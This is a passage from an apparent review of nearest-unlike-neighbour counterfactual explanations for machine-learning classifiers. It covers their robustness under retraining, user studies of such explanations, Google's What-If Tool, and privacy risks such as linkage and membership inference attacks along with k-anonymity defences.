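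The 94.3% probably overstates robustness to a changed model. The forest used to test these neighbours was trained on the same records, and forests usually reproduce their training labels very accurately. Because NICE accepts only neighbours that the network classifies correctly, the forest had to do little more than reproduce the correct label. This would also explain why the What-If Tool's search, which has no such rule, scores nearly nine points lower. In the other direction, the rule added only about two points, and the lead over DiCE was five points.

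An earlier study, *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020), supports the general pattern but did not test retrieval. On two credit datasets, it compared two methods that minimise the change with one that uses an autoencoder to stay close to the data, and checked whether the counterfactuals remained valid under other models of similar accuracy. Those from the autoencoder method did so more often in nearly every comparison, but required larger changes.

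In one of their examples, a refused borrower had been 30 to 59 days late with payments three times and more than 90 days late four times, but never 60 to 89 days late. One of the minimising methods suggested being 30 to 59 days late twice instead of three times, and 60 to 89 days late twice. The autoencoder suggested having no late payments at all. A different model is much more likely to approve a borrower with no late payments than one with the record the minimising method suggested.

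Pawelczyk and colleagues also prove that, with a perfect autoencoder, a data-supported counterfactual is less than twice as far away as the closest possible one. The distance to a retrieved counterfactual has no such limit, because the dataset may have no record near the closest supported point.

### Neighbours chosen for robustness

A program can also test each record for robustness before showing it, as Jiang and colleagues do with their method RNCE. They let every weight in the neural network vary by up to a small amount δ from its trained value, and use a solver to check whether a record keeps its class for every combination of weights in those ranges. RNCE returns the nearest unlike record that passes. An optional last step moves from that record towards the query in increments of 5% of the distance, to get a closer but synthetic result.

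They then checked unaltered neighbours against 15 retrained networks:

| Dataset | Plain neighbours: survived | Distance | Robust neighbours: survived | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 76% | 0.032 | 100% | 0.057 |
| COMPAS | 43% | 0.028 | 100% | 0.039 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 89% | 0.029 | 100% | 0.040 |
| HELOC (home loans) | 36% | 0.053 | 100% | 0.083 |

The scores are perfect partly because the researchers had raised δ until every counterfactual for a separate set of queries survived retraining. The counterfactuals were 38% to 78% farther from their queries. Explaining 20 queries from the Adult dataset took 16 seconds, compared with a tenth of a second for plain retrieval.

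Plain neighbours did much worse here than in the NICE benchmark. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, show how much such figures depend on the change. They tested eight methods on the same networks and queries, against eight kinds of change that included new starting weights, resampled data and a different architecture. Each network had 200 altered versions. The table gives the average share of counterfactuals that survived, followed by their distance from the query:

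| Method | Breast cancer | Diabetes | Wine | HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neighbour | 94.8%, 1.55 | 85.9%, 1.20 | 82.0%, 0.72 | 83.1%, 0.86 |
| RNCE | 98.5%, 1.57 | 97.9%, 1.34 | 98.9%, 0.86 | 99.2%, 0.95 |
| BetaRCE | 97.0%, 1.86 | 99.3%, 1.13 | 97.1%, 0.53 | 97.8%, 0.92 |
| APΔS | 58.5%, 0.69 | 83.5%, 0.28 | 95.7%, 0.24 | 94.7%, 0.36 |
| Wachter and colleagues' | 67.8%, 1.16 | 58.6%, 0.45 | 60.2%, 0.31 | 52.1%, 0.44 |

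BetaRCE and APΔS both construct points. BetaRCE tests them on 32 retrained models and APΔS on random small changes to the weights.

On HELOC, 83% of plain neighbours remained valid after the model changed, compared with 36% in Jiang and colleagues' earlier study. A likely reason is that some of the retrained networks in the earlier study had twice as much training data as the original, a bigger change than most in the newer benchmark.

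The neighbours were still more fragile than ordinary records. Averaged over the eight kinds of change, the altered networks reversed about 3% of predictions on test data, but about 14% of the neighbours changed class. This makes sense because the nearest record across the boundary is likely to be closer to it than most records are.

Choosing a robust neighbour instead added only 1% to 19% to the distance. This fits the earlier calculation that, with many features, the next few unlike neighbours are hardly farther away than the first. Jiang, Marzari and colleagues (2025) found the same in *RobustX* when they demonstrated their software on radar data. Only 51.6% of plain neighbours passed the interval test, at an average distance of 5.76, while all of RNCE's passed, at 6.03. The counterfactuals constructed by the method from *Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural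 Networks via Robust Optimisation* (2023) also all passed, at 6.02, so constructing new points reduced the distance very little compared with choosing a robust record.

### Distance from the query and depth past the boundary

Some of the neighbour's robustness comes from its distance. If a model approves incomes from £40,000 and retraining raises the minimum to £41,000, the closest possible counterfactual fails, but a neighbour at £42,000 is still approved. Thin dataset coverage causes the extra distance that keeps the neighbour valid.

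But distance from the query is a poor measure of that margin. Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) prove in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* that it is universally reliable only for linear models. A deep network's decision boundary can have several parts, and a point that moves away from one may approach another. In their experiments, distance explained only about 5% of the variation in how often counterfactuals failed, with one exception. The model's confidence at the counterfactual and how sharply its output could change nearby were better indicators.

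Kostrzewa and Zięba's results on the wine data agree. APΔS counterfactuals were a third as far away as the neighbours, yet 95.7% of them remained valid under the new network, against 82.0% of the neighbours. Wachter and colleagues' method produced more distant counterfactuals than APΔS, and only 60.2% of them remained valid. On the breast cancer data, though, the share for APΔS fell to 58.5%, and to 11% when the new network started from different weights. The APΔS guarantee covers small changes to one network's weights, and these changes altered fewer than 1% of predictions on average.

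The most robust method in that benchmark, RobX, adds random noise to a candidate and checks that the model's output stays high and steady. If it does not, RobX moves the candidate towards a real record that passes. At least 99.4% of its counterfactuals survived every kind of change on every dataset. This test comes closer to measuring how far a candidate lies past the decision boundary, and that depth probably explains much of the robustness that distance from the query does not. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) addresses robustness more directly by requiring that a set share of retrained models agree on the new class and that the point fit the data.

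Plain retrieval controls neither depth nor agreement, so a neighbour's robustness depends on where the nearest record is. More data near the boundary should bring closer neighbours that sit less deeply in the other class, and retraining would overturn these more easily. None of these experiments tested this by varying the density of the case base. If this is right, a lender with good coverage needs a robustness test more than one with poor coverage, but can also replace a fragile neighbour with the next one for a smaller increase in distance.

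## Studies with human participants

Most researchers evaluate counterfactual explanations only with measures that a program can calculate, such as distance, sparsity and robustness, and do not ask people whether the explanations helped. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, cite a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanation. Only 21% of the papers included any test with users, and in about 7% the researchers tested a specific property of the method they proposed.

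Some existing tests record participants' opinions, such as how satisfying they find an explanation or how much they trust the system. Others measure whether participants can predict what the system will do, or whether they get better at a task. Someone can be satisfied with an explanation and learn nothing from it, so a good result on one kind of test doesn't imply a good result on the other.

### Adding the unlike neighbour to the like one

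Early experiments tested how convincing people found cases as support for a prediction. In 2003, Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey found that people were more convinced by a similar case than by a rule. The 30 participants in Cummins and Bridge's KLEOR experiment chose only between cases with the same outcome as the query.

Gates, Leake and Wilkerson tested the nearest unlike neighbour itself in *Cases are King* (2023). Their dataset held 85 people who had just left a pub, described by gender, frame size, amount drunk, meal and drinking time. For each person, a case-based system found the most similar other record and predicted the same outcome, over or under the limit for driving. The 89 participants each worked through the same 12 people. With every prediction they saw one of four displays:

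- the nearest neighbour alone, which here is always the nearest like neighbour, because the system copies its class
- that neighbour with a table of its similarities to the query and differences from it
- that neighbour with the same comparison written as text
- that neighbour and the NUN

Each participant saw each display three times. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the explanation gave good information for assessing the system's decision making, whether it was convincing, and whether they would trust the system's future decisions. All three ratings are opinions, and participants did not have to make any predictions.

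The display with the NUN did worst. The table shows how much higher the other three scored, taking the midpoint of each published confidence interval as the average difference:

| Display compared with neighbour plus NUN | Goodness | Convincingness | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour alone | Not significant | +0.30 | +0.26 |
| Neighbour and table | +0.40 | +0.37 | +0.32 |
| Neighbour and text | +0.37 | Not significant | +0.25 |

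The differences are small. Eta squared, an estimate of the share of variation in ratings associated with the type of display, was 0.071 for goodness, 0.055 for convincingness and 0.052 for trust. Those figures cover all four displays, not just the one with the NUN. No display got a poor average rating. When Gates and colleagues adjusted for whether the prediction was correct and how similar the neighbour was, all nine comparisons became significant, with differences between 0.25 and 0.38.

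Participants' opinions also varied. The published percentages imply that 50 of the 89 found the neighbour alone more convincing on average than the pair, 19 found the pair more convincing, and 20 rated them equally.

Participants saw the NUN only alongside another case, and the system never used it to state what would have to change. The study therefore compares one record that supports the prediction with two records that disagree with each other, rather than comparing a like neighbour with an unlike one as rival explanations. It is unsurprising that people find the two conflicting records less convincing.

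Participants may also have been right to trust the system less after seeing the NUN. Gates and colleagues chose the 12 people so that the system got about half of them wrong, and did not tell the participants which. Suppose a man was under the limit, but the record most like his belongs to someone who was over, so the system wrongly predicts "over". Because there are only two possible outcomes, the NUN must be someone who was under, which is the man's true outcome. In about half the trials, then, the NUN was evidence for the right answer and a good reason to trust the system less. The adjustment for wrong predictions doesn't settle whether the lower trust was justified, because the published comparisons do not separate the NUN's effect on right predictions from its effect on wrong ones.

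Coverage also mattered, since the similarity of the nearest neighbour to the query affected ratings of convincingness and trust. Gates and colleagues think that less similar neighbours lowered the ratings, but they leave this for further study. They conclude that a case base needs sufficiently similar cases. Their participants were mostly young, and about 90% had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, so other people might react differently.

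Doyle, Walsh and Cunningham tried counterexamples in their 2006 evaluation, which covered bronchiolitis, an "e-clinic" and blood alcohol. Gates and colleagues report that the counterexample was useful when participants thought the system's recommendation was wrong, but had little effect overall. They describe the counterexample as the NUN in one place and as a case chosen by Doyle's hand-made utility function in another. The reported results fit the idea that an unlike case mainly helps people to reject bad predictions, since averaging over good and bad predictions would largely hide this benefit.

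In a much larger study, *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019) showed examples to 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website where people draw an object and a neural network tries to recognise it. Normative explanations showed other people's drawings of the same object. Comparative explanations showed similar drawings of different objects, so they are closer to NUNs. When the network failed to recognise a drawing, people who saw normative examples felt they understood the system better and thought it more capable. Comparative examples did not always improve people's opinion of the system, possibly because they exposed its limitations. A lower opinion was not necessarily mistaken, though, because the network had just failed. The study measured how well people felt they understood the system, which may differ from how well they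 actually understood it.

Ratings of a case's usefulness also depend heavily on who gives them. Walsh, Doyle and colleagues (2008), in *Comparison of the Evaluations of a Case-Based Reasoning Decision Support Tool*, collected opinions on the bronchiolitis system's output for 109 children, first from the clinicians who had treated them and then from two specialists. The explanation case always supported the system's prediction, so it was not a NUN. On a three-point scale, the two specialists gave the same rating for 59% of the cases, compared with 53% expected by chance. They agreed much better about whether to admit the child (92%, compared with 81% expected by chance). The clinicians also scored the system higher than the specialists did. A developer who asks one or two experts whether a retrieved case is useful may therefore learn little about what other users will think.

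### Satisfaction and understanding

Warren, Keane and Byrne measured opinion and accuracy in the same experiment. They told 127 participants that the app being tested predicts whether a drinker is over the limit, using weight, drinking time, gender, units drunk and whether the stomach was full. In training, each participant judged 40 drinkers and saw the correct answer after each one. One group also saw a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. A second group saw a causal explanation, for example that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. The control group saw only a description of the outcome. Everyone then judged 40 new drinkers without feedback or explanations.

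| Group | Participants | Correct answers | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 41 | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 43 | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Description only | 43 | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The percentages cover both phases. Guessing between "over" and "under" would give about 50%. Satisfaction and trust are sums of several ratings, each from 1 to 5.

The counterfactual group was significantly more accurate than the control group, but by fewer than four correct answers out of 80. Its advantage over the causal group was not significant. People were significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causal explanations, and trusted the system more, but neither satisfaction nor trust ratings differed significantly between the counterfactual and control groups. A developer who went by satisfaction would conclude that counterfactuals are much better than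 causal explanations and hardly better than none, which is nearly the reverse of what the accuracy results suggest.

Warren, Byrne and Keane returned to the subject in *Categorical and continuous features in counterfactual explanations of AI systems* (2023). According to Gates and colleagues, that study found that counterfactual explanations improved people's predictions slightly more than causal explanations did.

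Warren and colleagues review a more worrying experiment, which used a simulated blood-sugar app. Some participants saw a contrasting rule and others saw contrasting examples. Neither group predicted the system's output better than people without explanations, and participants tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong. Yet those who saw the rules reported understanding the system better. Warren and colleagues warn that such explanations could lead people to trust a system they don't understand.

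These studies did not test retrieved neighbours. Warren, Keane and Byrne made their counterfactuals by changing one feature of a drinker in steps, such as 15 kg or 15 minutes, until the outcome changed, so every counterfactual differed from the query in exactly one feature. People may well learn less from a NUN that differs in several features.

### Categories and numbers

The kind of feature made more difference than the kind of explanation. In the second phase of the experiment, each question named a feature to consider. Accuracy on questions about gender and stomach fullness rose significantly from the first phase to the second, while accuracy on units, weight and drinking time did not change significantly. In the second phase, people did better on gender than on any other feature, and better on stomach fullness than on weight or drinking time.

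This is weaker evidence about explanations than it may seem, because the improvement did not depend on the group. People who saw no explanation also got better at the categorical features, apparently by learning from the correct answers. The number of possible values may matter more than whether a feature is categorical. In the materials, drinking time had 60 different values and weight had 36, while gender and stomach fullness had two each. But the number of values can't fully explain the differences between features, because participants did better on gender than on stomach fullness in both phases.

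If people do learn more easily from categories, ordinary retrieval tends to return the wrong kind of neighbour. A mismatch in one category adds so much to the distance Brughmans and colleagues use that the nearest unlike neighbour will usually match the query's categories and differ in its numbers.

In their work on "better" counterfactuals, Warren and colleagues respond by converting the numbers to categories after the program has found a counterfactual. One version splits each feature at its median. In their alcohol data the median weight is 94 kg, so a woman's weight of 90 kg is labelled "low" and her counterfactual weight of 100 kg "high". This fails when both values are on the same side of the median, as 100 kg and 115 kg are, because they get the same label. When every difference had to remain after the conversion, the method found a counterfactual for about 39% of queries on average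 over seven datasets. Requiring one difference to remain raised this to about 80%. Their other version avoids the problem by labelling the counterfactual's value only as "higher" or "lower" than the query's.

They tested these versions on coverage and distance but not on people. The label "higher" also omits how much higher, which a loan applicant needs to know. It is still a guess that replacing a number with a label gives the benefit seen for naturally categorical features such as gender.

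### Close counterfactuals against real ones

A retrieved neighbour is a real data point but is usually farther from the input than a computed counterfactual. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, tested whether realism or closeness helps people more, expecting that realism would.

Their participants played an online game in which they kept a pack of aliens and had to discover what to feed them. In each of 12 rounds, a player chose up to six leaves from each of five plants, and the pack grew or shrank. The hidden rule was that growth increased with the amount of plant 2, but only if the meal had one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four of plant 5. After every second round, the player saw their last two meals and, for each, a meal that would have worked better. One group saw the closest such meal that an algorithm could compute. The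 other group saw "plausible" counterfactuals, which had to come from the model's training data, so these were in effect retrieved neighbours. (The model predicted a growth rate rather than a class, so they were not strictly nearest unlike neighbours.)

Of 100 players, 74 passed the researchers' checks for attention and effort, 40 in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group. The closest group ended with larger packs, but the difference was significant only in the last two rounds (0.69 and 1.10 standard deviations), not when averaged over the whole game. Kuhl and colleagues call the effect relatively small and say that larger studies need to confirm it.

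The closest group played more successfully, but the two groups rated the helpfulness of the feedback about equally, at 3.70 for the closest group and 3.64 for the plausible group on a five-point scale. The closest group was also no better at explaining the rule. When asked which plants mattered, it got 2.85 of five right on average, compared with 3.21 for the plausible group and 2.5 expected from guessing. The difference between the groups was not significant, but only the plausible group did significantly better than guessing. The closest group may therefore have understood less than its pack sizes suggest, since a player could also do well by copying the suggested meals.

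Kuhl and colleagues offer several reasons why closeness might help. People tend to find an alternative believable when it resembles what actually happened, so participants may have found the closest meals more plausible than the ones meant to be plausible. A near miss may also motivate people to try again, and a meal that differs in many ways takes more effort to compare. The experiment can't separate these reasons.

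For retrieval, the result suggests that extra distance disadvantages users as well as worsening benchmark scores. But realism could hardly have helped in this game. The players knew nothing about alien diets, so a meal from the data was no more credible to them than any other. Every meal was possible, and changing one plant never affected another. A loan applicant, however, needs to know whether anybody earns a suggested income at a given age, and can see from a real record that somebody does. The study is therefore better evidence about how people learn how an unfamiliar model works than about how they decide what they can achieve.

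The disadvantage of showing real records also depends on coverage, which Kuhl and colleagues controlled. Their full data contained all 32,768 combinations of leaves, each repeated 100 times. If they had kept all of it, every possible meal would have been a record, and the closest better meal would always have been real. They trained the model on a sample of 10,922 rows, which can include at most a third of the combinations, so that the two kinds of counterfactual would differ. Karimi and colleagues found hardly any gap between the neighbour and the closest possible counterfactual on COMPAS, but a very large one on Adult. A lender whose data resemble COMPAS would therefore lose little by showing real records, whatever the value of closeness. A lender with data like Adult might do better to adapt the neighbour, although Kuhl and colleagues did not test adapted neighbours on their players.

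### How many changes, and which ones

The evidence on sparsity is no firmer than when Keane and Smyth set their limit of two differences. Warren, Keane and Byrne report that participants in one study appeared to prefer three or four feature differences. The later paper on better counterfactuals gives two or three, apparently for the same study. Either way, people did not clearly prefer the fewest changes possible. Their preferences also do not show how many changes people can learn from.

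Warren, Keane and Byrne describe an experiment in which people judged counterfactuals from a model to be about as realistic and typical as real instances, but judged those made from randomly chosen values in the training data to be less so. The first result weakens one argument for retrieval, because people may not notice that a well-made synthetic counterfactual isn't a real case. The second supports the concern about methods that copy feature values, since people evidently notice when real values don't belong together.

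According to Warren and colleagues, Kirfel and Liefgreen found that people's opinion of an explanation's quality and clarity depended on whether it involved features that a person can alter. Their participants sometimes disagreed with AI researchers about which features those are. People are likely to think less of an explanation if the neighbour is of a different sex or twenty years younger, even if the two records are close by the distance measure.

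The form of the explanation may matter as much as its content. In another study that Warren and colleagues review, people judged a description of how the input would have to change to be fairer and more appropriate than an explanation by example. A lender can use the same neighbour for either, by showing Ann's whole record to the refused applicant or by saying only that an applicant one year older with £12,000 more income would have got the loan. Gates and colleagues tested only whole records, so the low ratings they found for the NUN may not apply to descriptions of the change.

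## Use in software and the disclosure of personal records

Developers can use Google's What-If Tool to find nearest unlike neighbours without writing code. After a developer loads a dataset and a trained model and selects a record, the tool displays that record's nearest unlike neighbour and highlights the features that differ.

In one demonstration by Wexler and colleagues, a nearest unlike neighbour drew attention to a quirk of a model that a user might not have thought to look for. The model is a neural network that predicts whether people in a census earn at least $50,000, and it puts a person with a capital gain of $3,411 in the lower group. That person's nearest unlike neighbour is slightly younger, works longer hours and has no capital gain. This looks odd because raising the first person's gain to $20,000 also changes the prediction. A plot of the network's output shows that it associates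 small gains with low incomes and large gains with high incomes, but does not treat a gain of zero as a clear sign of either.

The tool treats categorical features unusually: when two records differ on one, it adds to their distance the probability that two random records would share a value on that feature. This is 0.5 for an evenly split yes/no feature but only 0.001 for a feature with 1,000 equally common values. A difference of one standard deviation on a numerical feature adds 1.

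This rule probably influenced the best-known discovery made with the feature. MIT students trained a linear classifier on Boston police records to predict whether officers would search or frisk a person they had stopped. The students had not planned to study individual officers, but for many stops, the nearest unlike neighbour differed only in the officer's ID and the date and time. They concluded that the officer mattered more to the prediction than age, gender or race did.

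If 1,000 officers had each made the same number of stops, a different officer would add only 0.001 to the distance. The search would then choose a record with a different officer over one that differed in almost any other feature, even if race affected the prediction just as much. The model also used the date and time, so these neighbours alone can't show that the officer changed the prediction. They gave good reason to investigate the officer's effect, but changing only the officer's ID, which the tool allows, is a better test.

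Users can now replace the distance rule, according to the release notes for TensorBoard 2.1, which runs the tool as a plug-in and supports custom distance functions for counterfactuals. Coverage is harder to fix because the tool can only return records that the user has loaded. The census demonstration used only 500. Wexler and colleagues estimated that a laptop could handle about 100,000 rows of a table but only about 2,000 small images. A developer who loads a sample will therefore tend to see neighbours that are farther away than the nearest ones in the full dataset.

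Development of the What-If Tool has largely stopped. Its latest release dates from October 2021, according to RepositoryStats, which tracks software projects. On the tool's official Google Groups forum, a developer replied to a feature request in November 2022 by saying the team had no plans for such additions. TensorBoard 2.13 lists the plug-in as unsupported and directs users to the Learning Interpretability Tool instead. The code was still available in May 2025, when Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the last change as September 2024.

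### Libraries and recent research uses

Several programming libraries can also retrieve neighbours. Xplique implements Sim-Miss and Global-Sim, two variants of Cummins and Bridge's KLEOR method. It can return the nearest unlike neighbour as well as the semi-factual if the user requests "nuns". It compares predicted classes rather than recorded ones, so it avoids the false near misses that Cummins and Bridge had to correct for. It can also measure distance between a neural network's internal representations, which makes it usable for images.

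One mode of DiCE returns real records from the training data, as Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*. NICE does the same when its copying step is left out.

*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* proposes a system that chooses whether and how to explain a prediction based on two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty arises where the classes overlap, so some cases would stay ambiguous even with unlimited data. Epistemic uncertainty arises where the model has seen too little data. The system gives no explanation when epistemic uncertainty is high. Otherwise, it shows a counterfactual if aleatoric uncertainty is high and a list of important features if aleatoric uncertainty is low. The counterfactual is a real training record, the nearest one by Euclidean distance that has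 a different label.

They found that these neighbours were significantly closer where aleatoric uncertainty was higher. This is almost bound to happen, because records with different labels lie close together where classes overlap. Recorded labels and predictions also disagree most often there, so some of these close neighbours may not be counterfactuals. The rule for withholding explanations is more useful because it effectively checks coverage around the query.

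*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* presents a way to detect inputs unlike the training data, on the theory that such inputs tend to lie closer to decision boundaries. For each class other than the predicted one, the program finds a counterfactual among the embeddings and measures its distance from the input. It averages these distances and divides the average by the input's distance from the mean of the training data to get a score. A low score indicates that the input is unlike the training data.

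The table shows how often each detector rated a random unfamiliar image as more anomalous than a random familiar one, averaged over four sets of unfamiliar images. Guessing would give 50%.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to plain neighbours | 91.3% | 97.1% |
| Distance to NICE counterfactuals | 93.5% | 95.3% |
| Best of eight existing detectors | 93.4% | 82.9% |

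NICE's counterfactuals should usually be closer to the boundary than the neighbours it copies from, but the plain neighbours scored better on CIFAR-100, one of the two datasets. This suggests that the score depends on how the training data are distributed around the input as well as on closeness to the boundary.

### Identifying the person behind a neighbour

Developers who use these tools can usually see the data already, but a refused loan applicant cannot, so a lender that shows them a neighbour discloses somebody else's record. Goethals, Sörensen and Martens (2022), in *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations*, describe how an applicant could exploit this in what they call an explanation linkage attack.

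The attack depends on quasi-identifiers, which are features such as age, gender and city that other people can find out and that may together identify a person. Postcode, gender and date of birth are enough to identify 87% of Americans, according to one well-known estimate. The attacker is assumed to know the name and quasi-identifiers of everyone in the dataset, perhaps from a list of voters, but not their private attributes, such as salary.

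The full study appears in Goethals (2024), *Explaining prediction models to address ethical issues in business and society*, a doctoral thesis, with an example in which a bank refuses Lisa credit. These are Lisa and three of the ten people in the training data:

| Person | Age | Gender | City | Salary | Relationship | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisa (the query) | 21 | Female | Brussels | $50,000 | Single | Refused |
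| Fiona | 24 | Female | Antwerp | $60,000 | Single | Approved |
| Gina | 27 | Female | Antwerp | $80,000 | Married | Approved |
| Ingrid | 26 | Female | Antwerp | $60,000 | Single | Refused |

Fiona is Lisa's nearest unlike neighbour. The bank removes Fiona's name and tells Lisa that she would have got the credit if she were three years older, lived in Antwerp and earned $10,000 more. Lisa adds these differences to her own details and gets the profile of a 24-year-old woman in Antwerp who earns $60,000. Only Fiona fits this profile, so Lisa now knows Fiona's salary.

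Lisa also learns that Fiona is single like her, although the explanation does not mention relationship status. If an explanation lists every difference, any feature it leaves out must be the same for both people, so listing only the differences discloses as much as showing the whole record.

### Hiding the neighbour in a group

Goethals and colleagues' remedy is to make each explanation k-anonymous, meaning that its quasi-identifiers must fit at least k people in the training data. Their algorithm, CF-K, starts with the neighbour, picks one of the 20 most similar records with the desired outcome at random, and widens the quasi-identifiers to cover both people. It repeats this until at least k people fit, then makes small adjustments to improve the result. It runs the whole procedure three times and keeps the best version.

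In the example, combining Fiona's record with Gina's gives an age range of 24 to 27. Ingrid also fits, so the explanation is 3-anonymous. Lisa learns that a woman of 24 to 27 in Antwerp earns $60,000, but not which one.

The advice has also become less reliable, because the model would approve someone with Fiona's other details at age 24 or 25 but refuse the same person at 26 or 27. Half of the possible combinations therefore get the desired prediction, a share that Goethals and colleagues call the explanation's pureness. They also measure lost information by dividing the width of each quasi-identifier's range in the explanation by its full range in the data. Ages in the data span 47 years, so the loss is 3/47 for age and zero for gender and city, an average of about 2%.

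They tested CF-K on six datasets with k = 10, and compared it with Mondrian, a standard algorithm that anonymises a whole dataset before anyone retrieves from it:

| Dataset | Records | People with unique quasi-identifiers | Information lost: CF-K | Mondrian | Pureness: CF-K | Mondrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | 3% | 0.6% | 16% | 99.8% | 90% |
| Contraceptive choice | 1,473 | 4% | 3.8% | 7% | 93% | 69% |
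| German credit | 1,000 | 84% | 21% | 60% | 98.5% | 90.5% |
| Heart disease | 303 | 5% | 2.8% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Hospital | 8,160 | 6% | 3.4% | 26% | 91% | 64% |
| Informs | 5,000 | 76% | 10% | 36% | 85% | 72% |

CF-K did better because it has to hide only the neighbour it is about to show. But at a pureness of 85%, about one in seven ways of following the advice would still fail. CF-K also took between 4 and 32 seconds on average, so it loses most of the speed of retrieval. On the German credit data, CF-K's explanations were still closer to real records than NICE's adapted counterfactuals. Information loss was higher for the minority group in five of the six datasets, because fewer people share its members' quasi-identifiers.

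*Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) had earlier tested a simpler approach to 2-anonymous counterfactuals, without running CF-K itself, and its results were less encouraging. Anonymising the counterfactuals usually protected sensitive attributes better but greatly reduced the share of valid explanations, and one type of attack still often succeeded. CF-K may do better because it explicitly searches for pure explanations.

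Goethals acknowledges that k-anonymity can fail. If everyone in the group has the same salary, the attacker learns it without knowing who is who. In the example, two of the three women earn $60,000, so an attacker who guesses that Fiona does has a two-in-three chance of being right, higher than the one in three implied by the group's size. An attacker who knows that the bank refused Ingrid can also rule her out.

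Combining explanations can also reveal personal data. CF-K makes random choices, so it can build different age ranges around Fiona, all of which include her real age. One explanation with ages 24 to 27 and another with 21 to 24 would together reveal that she is 24. A lender could reduce this risk by storing one anonymised version of each record and using it in every explanation.

### Why thin coverage makes disclosure worse

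In a sparse region, few people share a record's quasi-identifiers, so its owner is easier to identify. German credit has eight quasi-identifiers and 1,000 records, and 84% of the people in it have a unique combination. Adult has five quasi-identifiers and nearly 49,000 records, and 3% of its people are unique. Uniqueness depends on the number of quasi-identifiers as well as the number of records, and the heart dataset, though smaller than German credit, has just two, age and sex.

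Hiding an isolated person also loses more detail, since CF-K has to widen the ranges further to find enough similar people. If ages in the data span 50 years, the average loss of 21% on the German credit dataset would turn an exact age into a range of more than ten years. The lender's applicants already get distant neighbours where coverage is thin, and anonymising those neighbours also makes the advice vaguer.

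An isolated record may also be the nearest unlike neighbour of many people. If Fiona were the only approved applicant under 30 in a region, the bank would show her record to most of the young applicants it refused there, and any of them could try to identify her. Class imbalance has a similar effect. The lender in the earlier example approved 1,000 of 100,000 applicants. If all 99,000 refused applicants asked for an explanation, the lender would show each approved record 99 times on average, and some far more often.

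Adding approved applicants near the decision boundary would spread requests for explanations over more people, but it would help privacy only if the new applicants had similar quasi-identifiers. Otherwise, the lender could expose more people whose quasi-identifiers are unique.

### Whether adapting the neighbour protects it

A program that copies only some of a neighbour's values reveals less about that person. If the bank changed only Lisa's salary, she would learn that $60,000 was enough, but the age and city in the counterfactual would be her own and would not help her identify Fiona. If it changed her city as well, the counterfactual would describe a 21-year-old woman in Antwerp, who matches nobody in the data, though Lisa might still suspect Fiona. Goethals warns that an ingenious attacker may be able to infer private values with high confidence from a slightly altered record.

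An adapted counterfactual can also turn out to be a real record. Babaei and colleagues counted how many training records were identical to each counterfactual, on average:

| Dataset | Features | Retrieved by DiCE | Adapted by NICE | Constructed by DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 8 | 3.45 | 3.02 | 0.001 |
| Adult | 9 | 1.22 | 0.76 | 0 |
| ACS income | 10 | 1.01 | 0.11 | 0 |
| HELOC | 23 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0 |

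The 0.81 is puzzling because a retrieved record should match at least itself. On COMPAS, NICE's counterfactuals matched almost as many real people as retrieved ones did. When a dataset has few features and few possible values, a mixture of two records often matches a third. The averages don't show how many counterfactuals had a match, because a few common profiles could account for most of the matches.

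Babaei and colleagues also tested membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a given person is in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive, for instance if the data come from a clinic. The attacker had a collection of released counterfactuals and 500 reference records, but no access to the model. The researchers combined scores from six existing attacks, which estimated how likely a person was to be in the data, mostly from how close the counterfactuals were to that person's record.

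On Adult, ACS income and HELOC, the combined attack ranked a training-set member above a non-member 49% to 53% of the time, which is close to guessing. On COMPAS, the smallest dataset, it did so 60% to 69% of the time. Babaei and colleagues conclude that more realistic counterfactuals are more vulnerable. But on COMPAS the rate was 69% for constructed counterfactuals, none of which matched a training record, and 62% for retrieved ones.

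Their conclusion has better support when the attacker accepts few false alarms. On HELOC, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members, the attack identified 4.7% of members from retrieved records and 0.9% from constructed counterfactuals. On Adult, the figures were 3.1% and about 1%.

These averages also understate the risk to the people whose records a lender shows. Anyone who recognises Fiona in an unaltered training record knows she is in the data without needing a statistical attack. The averages are low partly because most records in the training data are never shown. The attack also worked better on people close to the decision boundary, whose records are the most likely to be returned as neighbours.

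### Protecting the person who asks

Applicants normally have to reveal private information too, in order to get an explanation. *Private Counterfactual Retrieval* (2024) develops ways to retrieve a nearest-neighbour counterfactual while hiding the applicant's features from the institution, and *What If, But Privately* (2025) continues this work. Such privacy could make the linkage attack harder to stop, because an institution that can't see the queries may not notice someone sending many of them to find one person's record.

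Babaei and colleagues suggest using differential privacy to protect the people in the data. It adds controlled noise so that the output would be almost equally likely whether or not any one person's record was in the dataset. A lender that shows real records unchanged cannot give this guarantee, because if the bank deleted Fiona's record, Lisa would get a different neighbour.
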